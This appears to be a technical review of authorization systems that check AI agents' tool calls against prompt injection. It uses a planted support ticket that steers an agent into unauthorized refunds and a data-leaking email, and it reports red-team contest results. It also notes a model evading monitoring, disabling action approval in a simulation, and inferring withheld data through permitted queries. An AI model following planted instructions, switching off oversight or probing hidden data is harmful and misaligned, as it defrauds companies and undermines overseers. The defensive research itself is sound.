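The same research suggests caution about vendors who advertise the number of attacks they have trained against. The researchers retrained a model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and, separately, on 4,282 from another. In the worst test, new attacks hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks and the other version in 11. The larger collection apparently contained many rewordings of the same few tricks.

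A company can also have a second model screen the agent's input or actions. In an older result, Anthropic reports that improved safeguards for its browser agent reduced successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. But screening can also interfere with legitimate work. In one test that Help Net Security describes, a detector called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time because the detector discarded flagged documents, including data the agent needed.

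A system that does well in a fixed test may still fail once an attacker studies it. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of the automatic safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. No attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. A researcher then designed a targeted attack that worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

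Some screening systems read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to in adversarial tests. A rule that compares a refund with Dana's request does not depend on the model's written reasoning.

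Even a perfectly obedient model would lack some of the facts relevant to a refund. Dana's limit might have changed this morning, or a colleague might have refunded the same charge ten minutes ago. The support application could put these facts in the prompt, but the model would still have to apply them correctly every time. Uchibeke adds that a company can change a rule immediately but cannot retrain a model whenever company policy changes.

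Better models are still valuable because a per-call check also has gaps. Uchibeke acknowledges that his system does not evaluate content or prevent unintended side effects of permitted actions. Suppose Dana asks the agent to tell a customer that a $40 refund is on its way, and the agent writes $400. The recipient is correct and Dana requested the email, so a rule that checks only those two facts would allow it.

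## How a rule is applied to each tool call

Suppose Dana's employer decides that the support agent may refund at most $100 at a time. A system needs several steps to apply this rule, and a mistake in any of them can let through a refund that breaks it.

### From the model's output to a decision

When the model outputs call 2, the $400 refund on order 2207, a per-call system would handle it as follows:

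1. The enforcement point intercepts the call before the refund function runs.
2. It identifies the agent from a credential, not from anything in the call.
3. It translates the call into an action ("refund"), a resource (order 2207) and typed values (an amount of 400).
4. The decision point evaluates the policy.
5. The enforcement point runs the call, refuses it, or holds it until a person approves it.
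6. It logs the call and the decision.

Many agent frameworks make it easy to intercept tool calls by offering a hook, a function that the framework runs before every call. Uchibeke lists hooks in OpenClaw, Claude Code, LangChain and CrewAI, among others. The framework waits for the hook's result before running the tool, so if a planted ticket causes the model to request a refund, the request is still checked. A gateway between the agent and its tools can perform the same check.

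A rule can't rely on an identity that the model can influence. If the refund function took the requesting employee as an argument, the model would fill it in, and text in a ticket could lead it to enter a supervisor with a higher limit. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) have the platform attach the agent's identity to each call outside the arguments, so that an agent can't escape its restrictions by presenting itself as a different agent.

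The other facts a rule relies on need the same care. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example rule that allows bulk discounts for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter, but the quantity comes from the model's call. Checking such a value against a limit does not establish that it is true. Another of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, but takes the order date from the call's arguments. Unless something else verifies the date, an agent following instructions planted in text it reads could get an old order refunded by supplying a recent date.

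Translation requires someone to describe each tool to the policy system. Millstone and colleagues call the component that does this a connector. If the agent also has a general tool for running shell commands, it might be able to send the same $400 refund through that tool. The policy system would then receive only the action "run a command" and a line of text, so a rule about refund amounts would not apply. Millstone and colleagues say a system must deny or otherwise control any path the connector does not cover.

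### Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport is an open specification for these decisions, with a reference implementation. It expresses the decision as a function:

> authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, with its name, parameters and context. P is the agent's passport, a signed credential that lists the agent's capabilities and limits. Π is a policy pack, a set of rules for one kind of action. The function returns a decision D (ALLOW, DENY or ESCALATE) and a signed log entry L.

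Uchibeke's policy pack for refunds requires every call to include an amount, a currency and a reason code. It denies the refund if the amount exceeds the passport's limit per transaction, or if the currency or reason code is not on the passport's list. The algorithm runs in this order:

1. If the passport is not active, deny.
2. If the passport does not include the capability that the call requires, deny.
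3. Look up the policy pack for that capability. If there is none, deny.
4. If the passport's assurance level is below the pack's minimum, deny. The level reflects how thoroughly the registry has verified the passport's holder, from a self-declaration up to government identification or financial records.
5. Test each rule in the pack, and deny if one matches.
6. If the passport requires approval, escalate to a person.
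7. Otherwise, allow.

Evaluation does not use a model, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. The rules may only compare numbers and check whether a value is on a list, so evaluation always finishes, in time proportional to the number of rules (typically three to eight). If the authorization service is unavailable, the default is to deny the call.

These simple rules can use only information in the call and the passport, so the published algorithm cannot add up the day's spending to enforce the $25,000 daily cap in Uchibeke's sample passport. A draft of the next version keeps running totals.

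The guarantees hold only if the framework runs the hook before each call, the evaluation engine works as specified, and nobody steals the signing keys. Uchibeke therefore claims only that agents cannot bypass the check if the platform is trustworthy. That is a substantial condition, because an agent that can edit its framework's settings might be able to remove the hook, much as OpenAI's Astra turned off approval for individual actions in a simulation.

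Across 1,000 requests in each configuration, the cloud service took a median of 53 milliseconds to check a request, and 99% of requests took no more than 77. These figures exclude network time between the agent and the service. Looking up the passport took about 20 milliseconds, evaluating the policy 15 and signing the decision 10. Evaluation on a local machine was slower, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because the implementation starts a separate Python process.

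Dana's request needs at least two calls, one for the tickets and one for the refund, so the cloud checks would add about a tenth of a second plus network time. Uchibeke says the tools themselves usually take 200 milliseconds to several seconds. He has not tested the service at 10,000 decisions per second, a rate he considers typical of large companies.

The service signs each log entry before it answers but stores it afterwards, which takes about another 9 milliseconds. This keeps the delay short, but if the service crashed after answering and before storing the entry, the agent could make a refund that the log does not contain.

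### A contest to defeat the policy

Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, runs a public contest called Vault. Participants talk to an AI banking agent and try to persuade it to make an unauthorized transfer. By March 2026, the contest had produced 4,437 authorization decisions in 1,151 sessions. Uchibeke compares the easiest of its five tiers with the hardest:

| | Tier 1, permissive policy | Tier 5, restrictive policy |
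|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Policy decisions | 586 | 1,911 |
| Share of decisions that were denials | 1% | 100% |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

In tier 1, the agent could pay any merchant up to a high limit, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the model. The model declined to request a transfer in about a quarter of attempts. In tier 5, some participants convinced the model to request a transfer, but the policy engine denied every one, and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

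The tier 5 result is less impressive than it looks because no conversation could have led to a transfer. Uchibeke describes the restrictive policy as "zero capabilities, $0 limit", and under his algorithm an agent without capabilities fails the second check whatever it requests. Disconnecting the agent from the bank would have prevented transfers equally well, but it would also have blocked every legitimate one. Uchibeke does not report how many legitimate transfers the policy allowed.

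Another passage in the same paper describes tier 5 as a policy that permits transfers to listed recipients within set limits. This would be a harder test, because participants could look for a permitted transfer that still did harm. The published counts don't show which description is correct. All 1,911 decisions in tier 5 were denials, but the whole contest produced only 1,453 denials for a missing capability. At least 458 of the tier 5 denials therefore had another reason, and malformed requests account for only 150 of them. Under the published algorithm, an agent with no capabilities should not have produced the rest.

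The contest illustrates that persuading the model does not change the policy, but it is weak evidence of how well a usable policy would protect a bank. Participants chose their own tiers, did not have the policy, and mostly tried social engineering instead of attacking the software. Uchibeke also founded the company that runs the contest and sells the technology. He has promised to release the anonymized data with a companion paper.

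### A $100 cap in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for authorization policies that AWS developed. A Cedar rule specifies a principal, an action and a resource, and can add conditions. Dana's employer could write:

```text
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
)
when { context.input.amount <= 100 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
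  resource is Order
)
when { resource.disputed };
```

Cedar denies a call unless at least one `permit` rule matches it. A matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`, and the order of the rules makes no difference. If neither order is under dispute, the four calls fare as follows:

| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund $40 on order 1182 | Allowed | The amount is within the cap |
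| 2. Refund $400 on order 2207 | Denied | No `permit` rule covers the amount |
| 3. Refund $90 on order 2207 | Allowed | The amount is within the cap |
| 4. Email the customer list | Denied | No `permit` rule covers email |

The agent also has to answer customers, so the company would soon add a `permit` rule for email. Call 4 would then go through unless the new rule also restricted the recipient or the content. Call 3 passes because the cap does not depend on what Dana asked for. Stopping it requires a rule derived from her request.

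Small mistakes in a rule can change its effect. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes one example as limiting refunds to $500 or less, but the code has `< 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. A rule that allows refunds up to and including $100 needs `<=`.

Cedar's designers left out loops and other features that would make its rules hard to analyze. A tool called Cedar Analysis can therefore translate a set of rules into mathematical formulas and look for logical errors. In one of AWS's examples, a rule requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once, so it can never allow anything.

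The tool can also compare two versions of a policy. AWS gives the example of a bulk-discount rule with an exception for limited-edition products. An administrator adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition units, which the old version excluded from the discount, now gets it. Cedar Analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, even though it is longer and looks stricter. The tool cannot detect that the company wrote $1,000 when it meant $100, since both are valid rules.

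### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy

AWS sells per-call authorization with Cedar as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. The feature, Policy in AgentCore, became generally available in 13 AWS regions in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Once an administrator attaches a policy engine to the gateway between agents and their tools, the gateway refuses every tool call that no `permit` rule covers.

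Each MCP tool becomes a Cedar action, and the call's arguments become values that rules can test, but the resource is always the gateway. The `forbid` rule above would therefore not work in AgentCore as written, because the gateway is not an order and has no record of a dispute. AWS's documentation describes rules that use the caller's identity, the arguments, the clock and a few other signals, but not the company's billing records. The payments service would still have to check for disputes and duplicate charges.

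According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, when an agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway leaves out any tool that the policy would deny in all circumstances. The gateway may still deny a particular call to a listed tool, because it creates the list before the model supplies the call's arguments. The support agent's list would include the refund tool, but its $400 refund would fail with the message "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)."

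According to the same page, Policy in AgentCore checks only MCP tools. MCP servers can also offer resources, such as files for an application to read, and the gateway always allows requests for them. If Dana's employer made the customer list available as an MCP resource, no Cedar rule would control who reads it. To control access with Cedar, the company would have to offer the list through a tool instead.

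Administrators can test a policy in log-only mode, in which the engine records its decisions but does not enforce them. Dana's employer could run the $100 cap this way for a month and count how many legitimate refunds it would have blocked. The gateway fails closed, so if it lacks permission to evaluate the policy, it denies all tool calls, even those that a rule permits.

Some newer features go beyond plain Cedar. A rule can forbid a call when a content classifier's score exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. Because the score is an estimate, the classifier's errors can lead to wrong decisions. Rules can also depend on earlier calls in the same session. AWS created Dogwood, a separate language that builds on Cedar, for these rules. Existing Cedar rules work in Dogwood unchanged, according to InfoQ (2026).

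Administrators who don't want to write Cedar can describe a rule in English. A language model drafts the rule. The service checks that the draft refers to real tools and arguments, and runs Cedar Analysis on it. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another AWS service, announced in December 2026, that also uses automated reasoning to enforce companies' rules on tool calls. In its article about choosing Cedar, AWS is describing its own product. It bases the choice on the language's properties and reports no trials with agents.

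### What a denial reveals

Uchibeke's specification returns a reason with each denial so that the agent can explain the problem to the user. In his example, a $500 payment is denied because it exceeds a $100 limit. Such a reason would help Dana, who could ask a supervisor to issue the refund. But it would also help an agent acting on the planted ticket. After the $400 refund failed, the agent could use the stated limit to try again with $90 (call 3).

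Millstone and colleagues give the agent only a generic failure message. The agent may then waste time retrying, or tell Dana that the payments service is broken. The company could avoid both problems by sending the explanation to Dana's screen and only the generic message to the model. Even then, an agent that can make many calls could find the limit by trying different amounts.

### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement

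Allowing a call does not control what the call returns. Suppose the agent may read customer records, and each record contains a phone number, a home address and private notes. Once the tool returns a record, all of it is in the model's input and can end up in a later email.

Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), the system that Millstone and colleagues propose, therefore checks both the call and the response. Redpanda Data, where they work, has a production version, but they tested a simplified prototype that uses Cedar for its basic decisions.

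OBPE combines two policies. The owner of the data writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do. A separate agent policy can narrow this for a particular agent but never widen it. If E(S) is the set of exchanges that owner policy S allows by itself, and E(S, A) is the set that remains after adding agent policy A, then:

> E(S, A) ⊆ E(S)

This is close to Kuhn's proposal to treat a role as an upper limit that other rules can only reduce. OBPE applies it to the details of a request as well as to the decision. Suppose the owner policy lets support agents read the names, email addresses and phone numbers of up to 500 customers at a time. The team that runs Dana's agent adds a policy that allows names, email addresses and private notes, for up to 100 customers with open tickets. The system combines them as follows:

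- The agent gets only the fields that both policies allow, which are names and email addresses. The private notes stay hidden because the owner policy does not include them.
- The lower limit applies, so the agent gets at most 100 records.
- Both sets of filters apply, so every record must belong to a customer with an open ticket.

The proxy first decides whether to permit, deny or hold the call. If it permits the call, it can narrow the request before sending it on. When the response arrives, the proxy removes records the agent isn't allowed to see, then removes or masks fields, and passes the rest to the model. Millstone and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the order of the rules does not affect the result and adding a restriction cannot give the agent more access. The proof assumes the owner policy is right. If the owner sets the ceiling too high, OBPE will still enforce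 it, and the agent will have too much access.

At the support desk, these policies would reduce the damage from call 4, because the agent cannot email a customer list it never received. They would not remove the planted request from the ticket, because Dana's agent needs the ticket's text to summarize it. They also would not stop call 3 without a rule about which orders the agent may refund.

Filtering responses also takes more preparation than checking calls. The proxy has to determine which part of a response is a phone number, but few tools declare the structure of what they return. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 100 popular open-source MCP servers, in which only 234 of 1,856 tools had an output schema. For the others, someone would have to write a schema and keep it up to date.

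### The trials of OBPE

Millstone and colleagues tested OBPE with 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers ran each task three times with each of 17 combinations of a model and a set of protections, for a total of 3,621 trials.

A security failure meant that protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change took effect in the simulated service. Logs provided the evidence for all three. A language model judged whether the agent had fulfilled the task. A completion was "safe-useful" if the agent did the allowed work without a security failure or any other disclosure of protected facts.

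The main comparison gave the agents a prompt with six rules for handling data, with or without OBPE. Some agents also ran with neither:

| Outcome | No rules, no OBPE | Six rules in the prompt | Six rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
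| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe-useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt made the final answers much more discreet but did little to keep protected data from the model or to prevent forbidden changes, which is good evidence for putting the check outside the model. A separate model that reviewed the agent's messages did not help much either, because it acted only after the tools had run. In a comparison on Sonnet, the failure rate was 58.6% with this reviewer and 0.0% with OBPE. The reviewer also required 930 extra model calls, while OBPE required none. Millstone and colleagues did not measure how much time OBPE adds.

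Some tasks came in many versions, so the researchers also calculated the difference with equal weight for each group of related tasks. By this measure, OBPE reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) and raised safe-useful completion by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). With GPT-5 as a second judge, the gain in safe-useful completion was 19.1 points. These are better estimates of the effect than the larger gaps in the table.

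The definition of a security failure also favors OBPE. In most of the failures with the prompt alone, protected data reached the model, which OBPE prevents, but the agent often did nothing harmful with the data. For a company that worries only about leaked answers and forbidden changes, the failure rates with the prompt alone are 3.7% and 5.5%, not 57.6%. But once an agent has the data, only the model's behavior keeps it from using that data in the next call.

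Task fulfilment fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but the policy was supposed to deny 10 of the 71 tasks and hold two, and the judge counted all 12 as unfulfilled. Agents fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which OBPE narrowed the request or response, and 90.0% of the five in which it changed nothing. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often OBPE would interfere with ordinary work.

Another experiment added OBPE's protections to Sonnet in stages. With only the controls that block calls, narrow queries and filter records, 46.7% of trials were free of security failures. Removing protected fields raised this to 69.4%. Masking other fields and restricting what agents could write raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns such as passwords in free text raised it to 100%. The tasks emphasize sensitive data, so these percentages would probably be different for an agent that mainly issues refunds.

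In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the agents on 20 tasks, adapting its requests after each reply. It caused a security failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with the prompt alone and in 2 of 227 with OBPE. The attacker did not have the policy and did not try to break the proxy.

A defect in the simulated services affected 116 trials in the main comparison, sometimes by broadening a search that OBPE had narrowed. Excluding these trials barely changed the reduction in failures, which was then 40.5 points.

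### Values that leaked through permitted data

In four of the 1,065 trials with every OBPE protection active, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that OBPE had withheld. The model had guessed the address from the person's name and the company's usual email format. In some cases, it gave the address while explaining why it would not disclose it.

In another trial, an agent used row counts to learn about hidden addresses. It searched the protected email field for "@partner" and got two matches, then searched for "yara" and "singh" and got one match each. OBPE masked the addresses in the results, but the simulated service still searched the real ones, so the counts revealed parts of them. Researchers described this kind of attack on statistical databases in the 1970s. The logs recorded no security failure because the agent never received or reported a complete address.

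A company could block searches on hidden fields, but some legitimate filters depend on those fields. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts, refusing searches that match only a few people, or limiting how many searches an agent can make. They did not test any of these defences.

The trials also did not test OBPE with live versions of Jira and ServiceNow, with tools connected through MCP, or with streamed responses. The prototype could remove protected fields from some updates, but the trials did not cover the production version's broader controls on writing. They also did not evaluate rules about totals or earlier events, or human approval of held calls.

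### Holding a call for a person

Some calls are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly forbidden. Dana's employer might allow refunds up to $100 automatically, refuse those above her $500 limit, and ask her about everything in between. Call 2, a $400 refund on order 2207, would then wait for Dana's approval. She would realize that she had not requested it and reject it.

Millstone and colleagues give an example rule that holds changes to the most urgent issues for up to an hour until the on-call lead approves them. They set several conditions for doing this safely:

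- The system stores an exact copy of the call and sends nothing to the service while it waits.
- The agent cannot read or write to the channel through which the person responds.
- The system verifies that the person has the authority to approve the call.
- Approval releases only the stored copy, so the agent cannot change the amount or the order afterwards.
- The first valid decision is final, and the system denies the call if nobody responds before the deadline.
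- The receiving service can recognize a repeated request, so that a crash does not lead to two refunds.

An approval also cannot override the owner policy. If the payments team caps refunds at $500, a supervisor cannot authorize a $600 refund by approving a held call.

The research prototypes implement only part of this. Millstone and colleagues' prototype can hold a call but never sends it on after approval, and its stored copy omits some parts of the request. They say Redpanda's production version completes the process, but they present no evidence about how it performs. The Open Agent Passport specification includes ESCALATE, but the reference implementation does not, so companies have to build the approval step themselves. Millstone and colleagues reviewed AWS's documentation in August 2026 and found no way for Policy in AgentCore to hold a call for an outside decision.

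The main practical difficulty is the number of approval requests. AWS warns that relying on people as the main control leads to approval fatigue. If Dana has to confirm 50 legitimate refunds a day, she may well approve the 51st without reading the order number. Millstone and colleagues are also concerned that people could approve calls without checking them, and they recommend treating a rising number of held calls as a reason to review the policy.

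The threshold determines which mistakes she can catch. With automatic approval up to $100, call 3 goes through without her knowledge because it is for $90. If the company lowered the threshold to zero, she would be notified of call 3 but would also have to confirm the $40 refund she had just requested.

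## Tying permission to the task, the source of the data and earlier calls

A $100 cap on each refund stops the $400 refund but leaves three gaps. It allows call 3, the $90 refund on order 2207. Separate fixed rules for each tool would let the agent both read customer records and send email, a combination that can leak the customer list. The cap would also allow fifty $90 refunds, totaling $4,500. To close these gaps, the decision point needs to check each call against what Dana asked for, where the call's values came from, and what the agent has already done.

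### Intent certificates

Zhu and Wang call their short-lived record of a request an intent certificate. The server derives it only from the user's authenticated message. Tickets, attachments, tool results and the agent's stored memory may help the agent plan, but they cannot add anything to the certificate. For Dana's request, it might contain:

- the permitted kinds of action, which are reading, summarizing and refunding;
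- the permitted objects, which are today's tickets and order 1182;
- the largest permitted effect, which is one refund of $40;
- an expiry time, and the identities of Dana, her agent and the session.

The server shows the model only the tools that the certificate covers, so Dana's agent would have no email tool for this task. When the model requests a refund, the server checks the order and amount against the certificate. Call 3 fails because the certificate does not include order 2207.

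A certificate can only narrow the company's existing policy, but a faulty one might not narrow it. If the server misread Dana's message as a request to refund any order, call 3 would pass.

Models often get the details of a request wrong. Zhu and Wang had three open-weight models write certificates for 55 synthetic requests. The models identified the right kind of action 73% to 85% of the time but the right objects only 18% to 58% of the time.

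In their main test, Zhu and Wang ran 34 synthetic tasks three times with each model, for 306 trials. No unsafe action took effect in the 198 trials where the task contained an attack or an ambiguity. However, the system accepted 40 unsafe requests as drafts for a person to review, at rates of 9% to 27% depending on the model. In 24 of the 40, the request increased an amount that the certificate had not limited tightly enough. A draft moves no money, but it takes up a reviewer's time, and the reviewer may approve it by mistake.

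The certificates may have done little to prevent unsafe actions, because they work on top of OpenPort, which already turns risky changes into drafts. Zhu and Wang also ran 176 synthetic tasks with scripted calls instead of a model, and no unsafe action took effect even with OpenPort alone. Correct certificates did help in that test by hiding unnecessary high-risk tools and rejecting the unsafe drafts. The researchers did not repeat the 306 trials with OpenPort alone, so those trials cannot isolate the certificates' effect.

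The system also got little ordinary work done. None of the 108 ordinary trials finished without review. The agents produced a usable draft in 36 and made a malformed call in 67. The researchers then re-scored the recorded trials with a stricter treatment of limits, which eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but also reduced the number of usable drafts from 36 to 15. They designed the stricter treatment after examining the failures, so it might do worse on new tasks.

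### ToolFence: fixing each argument

A certificate that permits refunds but omits the order number would let call 3 through. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, therefore set a condition on each sensitive argument. Before the agent starts, an isolated model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls. It receives only the request and tool definitions that the company has reviewed, so text planted in a ticket does not reach it. Each argument gets one of three conditions:

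| Condition | Permitted values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attested | The exact value in the user's request or a trusted record | The order number Dana typed |
| Derived | A value that a specified tool returned in the current session | An order number from a billing search |
| Free | Any value | The wording of a summary |

For Dana's refund, the entry would be:

```text
tool:    refund
order:   1182  (attested)
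amount:  40    (attested)
uses:    1
```

A program with no model in it checks every call against this list. When the agent requests the $90 refund on order 2207, the tool matches but the order and amount do not, so the program denies the call before it reaches the payments service. The program would also deny a $40 refund on order 2207, because the order number is wrong.

The correct refund can go through only once. The program reserves the single-use permission before it sends the call and marks it as used when the payments service confirms the refund. If the service verifiably did not make the refund, the program makes the permission available again. If the connection drops and the outcome is unknown, the permission stays reserved so that the agent cannot pay twice by trying again.

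Dana might instead ask the agent to refund all of today's duplicate charges, without typing any order numbers. The order number would then need a derived condition, such as matching a result from a billing search for duplicate charges. Order 2207 would pass only if that search returned it. The protection depends on choosing the right source, because if the condition accepted order numbers from the ticket tool, the planted number in the ticket would pass.

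The initial list may also omit a step that the agent needs. ToolFence then has a second isolated model check whether the user's request justifies the missing permission. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, agents under attack completed 44.3% of their tasks with this review, 35.8% without it, and 40.1% with no protection. Removing the checks on arguments barely changed how many tasks the agents completed, but it raised the share of successful attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%.

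In another experiment, Li and colleagues measured how many of 285 unauthorized calls got through as they added checks. When they checked only the tool, 89% got through. Also checking the source of the arguments reduced this to 81%, adding a check on the stage of the task reduced it to 41%, and limiting how many times a permission could be used reduced it to 1.8%. The researchers had deliberately included calls that came at the wrong stage or relied on a permission that was already used up, so the last two drops partly reflect how they built the test.

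The five calls that still got through all came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence could not detect the fraud because the number came from the user. Similarly, if Dana read the planted ticket and typed order 2207 into her request, ToolFence would accept the wrong order number.

### AgentCap: one token for each capability

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses Hardy's idea of capabilities. A policy engine examines each proposed call and, if it approves, issues a signed token for that one action on that one resource. A gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. In the paper's sample policy for payments, the agent must have permission to check the account balance before it can get a payment token, which lasts 30 seconds and allows one transfer.

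With AgentCap, a developer writes the policy in advance, and no model has to interpret Dana's request. The agent must declare a purpose from a list that the policy permits, such as paying a bill. This would not stop call 3, because the model could accurately declare that it is issuing a refund. However, the policy can also mark the order number as a protected argument, and AgentCap then rejects any order number that appears only in untrusted content. It would accept 1182, which is in Dana's message, and reject 2207, which is only in the ticket.

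Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, the set of everyday agent tasks used in the retraining experiments. The table also includes AgentLAB, whose attacks spread instructions over several records and steps, and InjecAgent, another public set of attacks on agents.

| System | Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without the system | With the system | Change in ordinary tasks completed | Reported by |
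|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | −2.0 points | Li and colleagues |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB, Qwen3-max | 76.3% | 29.4% | −1.3 points | Li and colleagues |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points | Suresh and Gao |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points | Suresh and Gao |
| AgentCap | InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −11.7 points | Suresh and Gao |

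The teams used different models and attacks, so the table does not show which system is better. ToolFence's weakest result is on AgentLAB. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may then grant too much permission. Some attacks succeeded against AgentCap because the policy did not protect the relevant argument or did not label the relevant field as untrusted. Others only aimed to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls does not cover.

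AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which by default starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each denial. The sample payment policy requires a score of 0.8, so after one denial the agent could make no payments. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 of them to qualify again. With these settings, someone who planted a ticket could stop all of Dana's refunds by provoking one forbidden call.

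### Labels on data: CaMeL and PCAS

A rule about recipients would not stop the agent from emailing the customer list in reply to the planted ticket. To block that email, the system would need data showing that the list came from confidential records and that the request came from a stranger.

Researchers often compare newer systems with CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in 2025. As Li and colleagues describe it, one model plans the task from the user's trusted request, and a separate, quarantined model processes untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and who may read it. For Dana's request, the plan would be to fetch the tickets, summarize them and refund $40 on order 1182. A ticket could affect the summary but not add a refund to the plan. If a label restricted the customer list to staff, the interpreter would not send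 it to an outside address.

Separating the plan from the data seems to make agents much less useful. In Li and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3% without protection. On a subset of 200 cases, CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an unprotected agent, while ToolFence took 1.6 times as long. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18% to 31% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo and none on AgentDyn, a benchmark where the agent often has to find its targets in outside content. Both teams were promoting competing systems. Zhang and colleagues had also adapted CaMeL for their tests, which may partly explain why it scored zero on AgentDyn with all four models.

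PCAS, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), leaves the agent free to plan but records what each action depends on. Its policies use Datalog, a language of logical rules. For the support desk, a policy in that style might read as follows, where `:-` means "if":

```text
tainted(X) :- from_ticket(X).
tainted(X) :- depends_on(X, Y), tainted(Y).
secret(X)  :- from_customer_records(X).
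secret(X)  :- depends_on(X, Y), secret(Y).
block(X)   :- outgoing_email(X), tainted(X), secret(X).
```

In call 4, the agent writes the email after reading the planted ticket, so the email is tainted. It contains the customer list, so it is also secret, and the last rule blocks it. The second and fourth rules carry the labels through any number of steps, so the last rule would still block the email if the agent first copied the list into a note and emailed that.

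These rules would also block many legitimate emails, because a reply to a customer usually depends on both the customer's ticket and the customer's records. The company would need an exception, perhaps for emails that contain only the recipient's own records or that Dana has approved. The language can express an approval requirement, but recording dependencies accurately is harder, because nobody can easily tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output. A cautious system has to assume that all of them did, so the labels spread to almost everything the agent writes.

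Uchibeke reports that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across leading models, with no violations in runs where it was active. Compliance and the absence of violations must be measured differently here, since an agent can avoid every forbidden action and still fail to do what a policy requires.

### Limits on totals and combinations

To stop fifty refunds of $90, the decision point has to keep a running total. If the daily limit is L, and a₁ to aₙ₋₁ are the refunds the agent has already made, it allows the next refund aₙ only if:

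> a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ L

With a $1,000 limit, eleven $90 refunds would pass, for a total of $990, and the twelfth would fail. The limit caps the company's losses but does not identify the wrong refunds. If planted tickets use up the limit in the morning, the agent will refuse Dana's legitimate refunds in the afternoon.

The company also has to decide whether a limit applies per task, per token or per day. ToolFence counts uses within one task, so if Dana sends fifty messages that each request a refund, the agent can make fifty refunds. AgentCap's sample token allows one transfer, but the agent can request a new token for the next one. A daily limit has to cover all of the agent's tasks and any copies of it running at the same time.

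Simultaneous calls can together exceed a limit that each would satisfy alone. Suppose two copies of the agent each find a total of $950 and each request a $40 refund. Either refund alone would bring the total to $990, but together they bring it to $1,030. ToolFence prevents this problem for limits on the number of uses by checking the count and reserving a use in a single step that no other call can interrupt. A limit on amounts needs the same kind of uninterrupted check and reservation.

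AgentCap policies can also prevent an agent from holding two kinds of permission in the same session. Under Suresh and Gao's sample policy for customer service, no session can combine access to sensitive data with outside communication. This would stop Dana's agent from reading the customer list and then emailing it, but the agent often needs both permissions to answer a customer. The company could give the two jobs to separate agents, although it would then have to control what one agent passes to the other.

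### What several permitted reads can reveal

Some leaks come from what an agent can infer from records that aren't confidential themselves. In an example from *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a retailer's customer-service agent has to report a customer's loyalty points and the overall status of her deliveries. The agent also retrieves her individual purchases and recent address changes, from which it can infer that she is probably pregnant and may be moving. A filter that searched these records for mentions of a pregnancy would find none.

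An accurate intent certificate could have prevented this, because the task did not require the purchases or the address changes. But if Dana asked for a review of the customer's orders and addresses, the task would require both reads. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, points out that several responses may each comply with a policy but together disclose something that none discloses alone. The pieces may come from different steps of one agent's work or from messages between agents.

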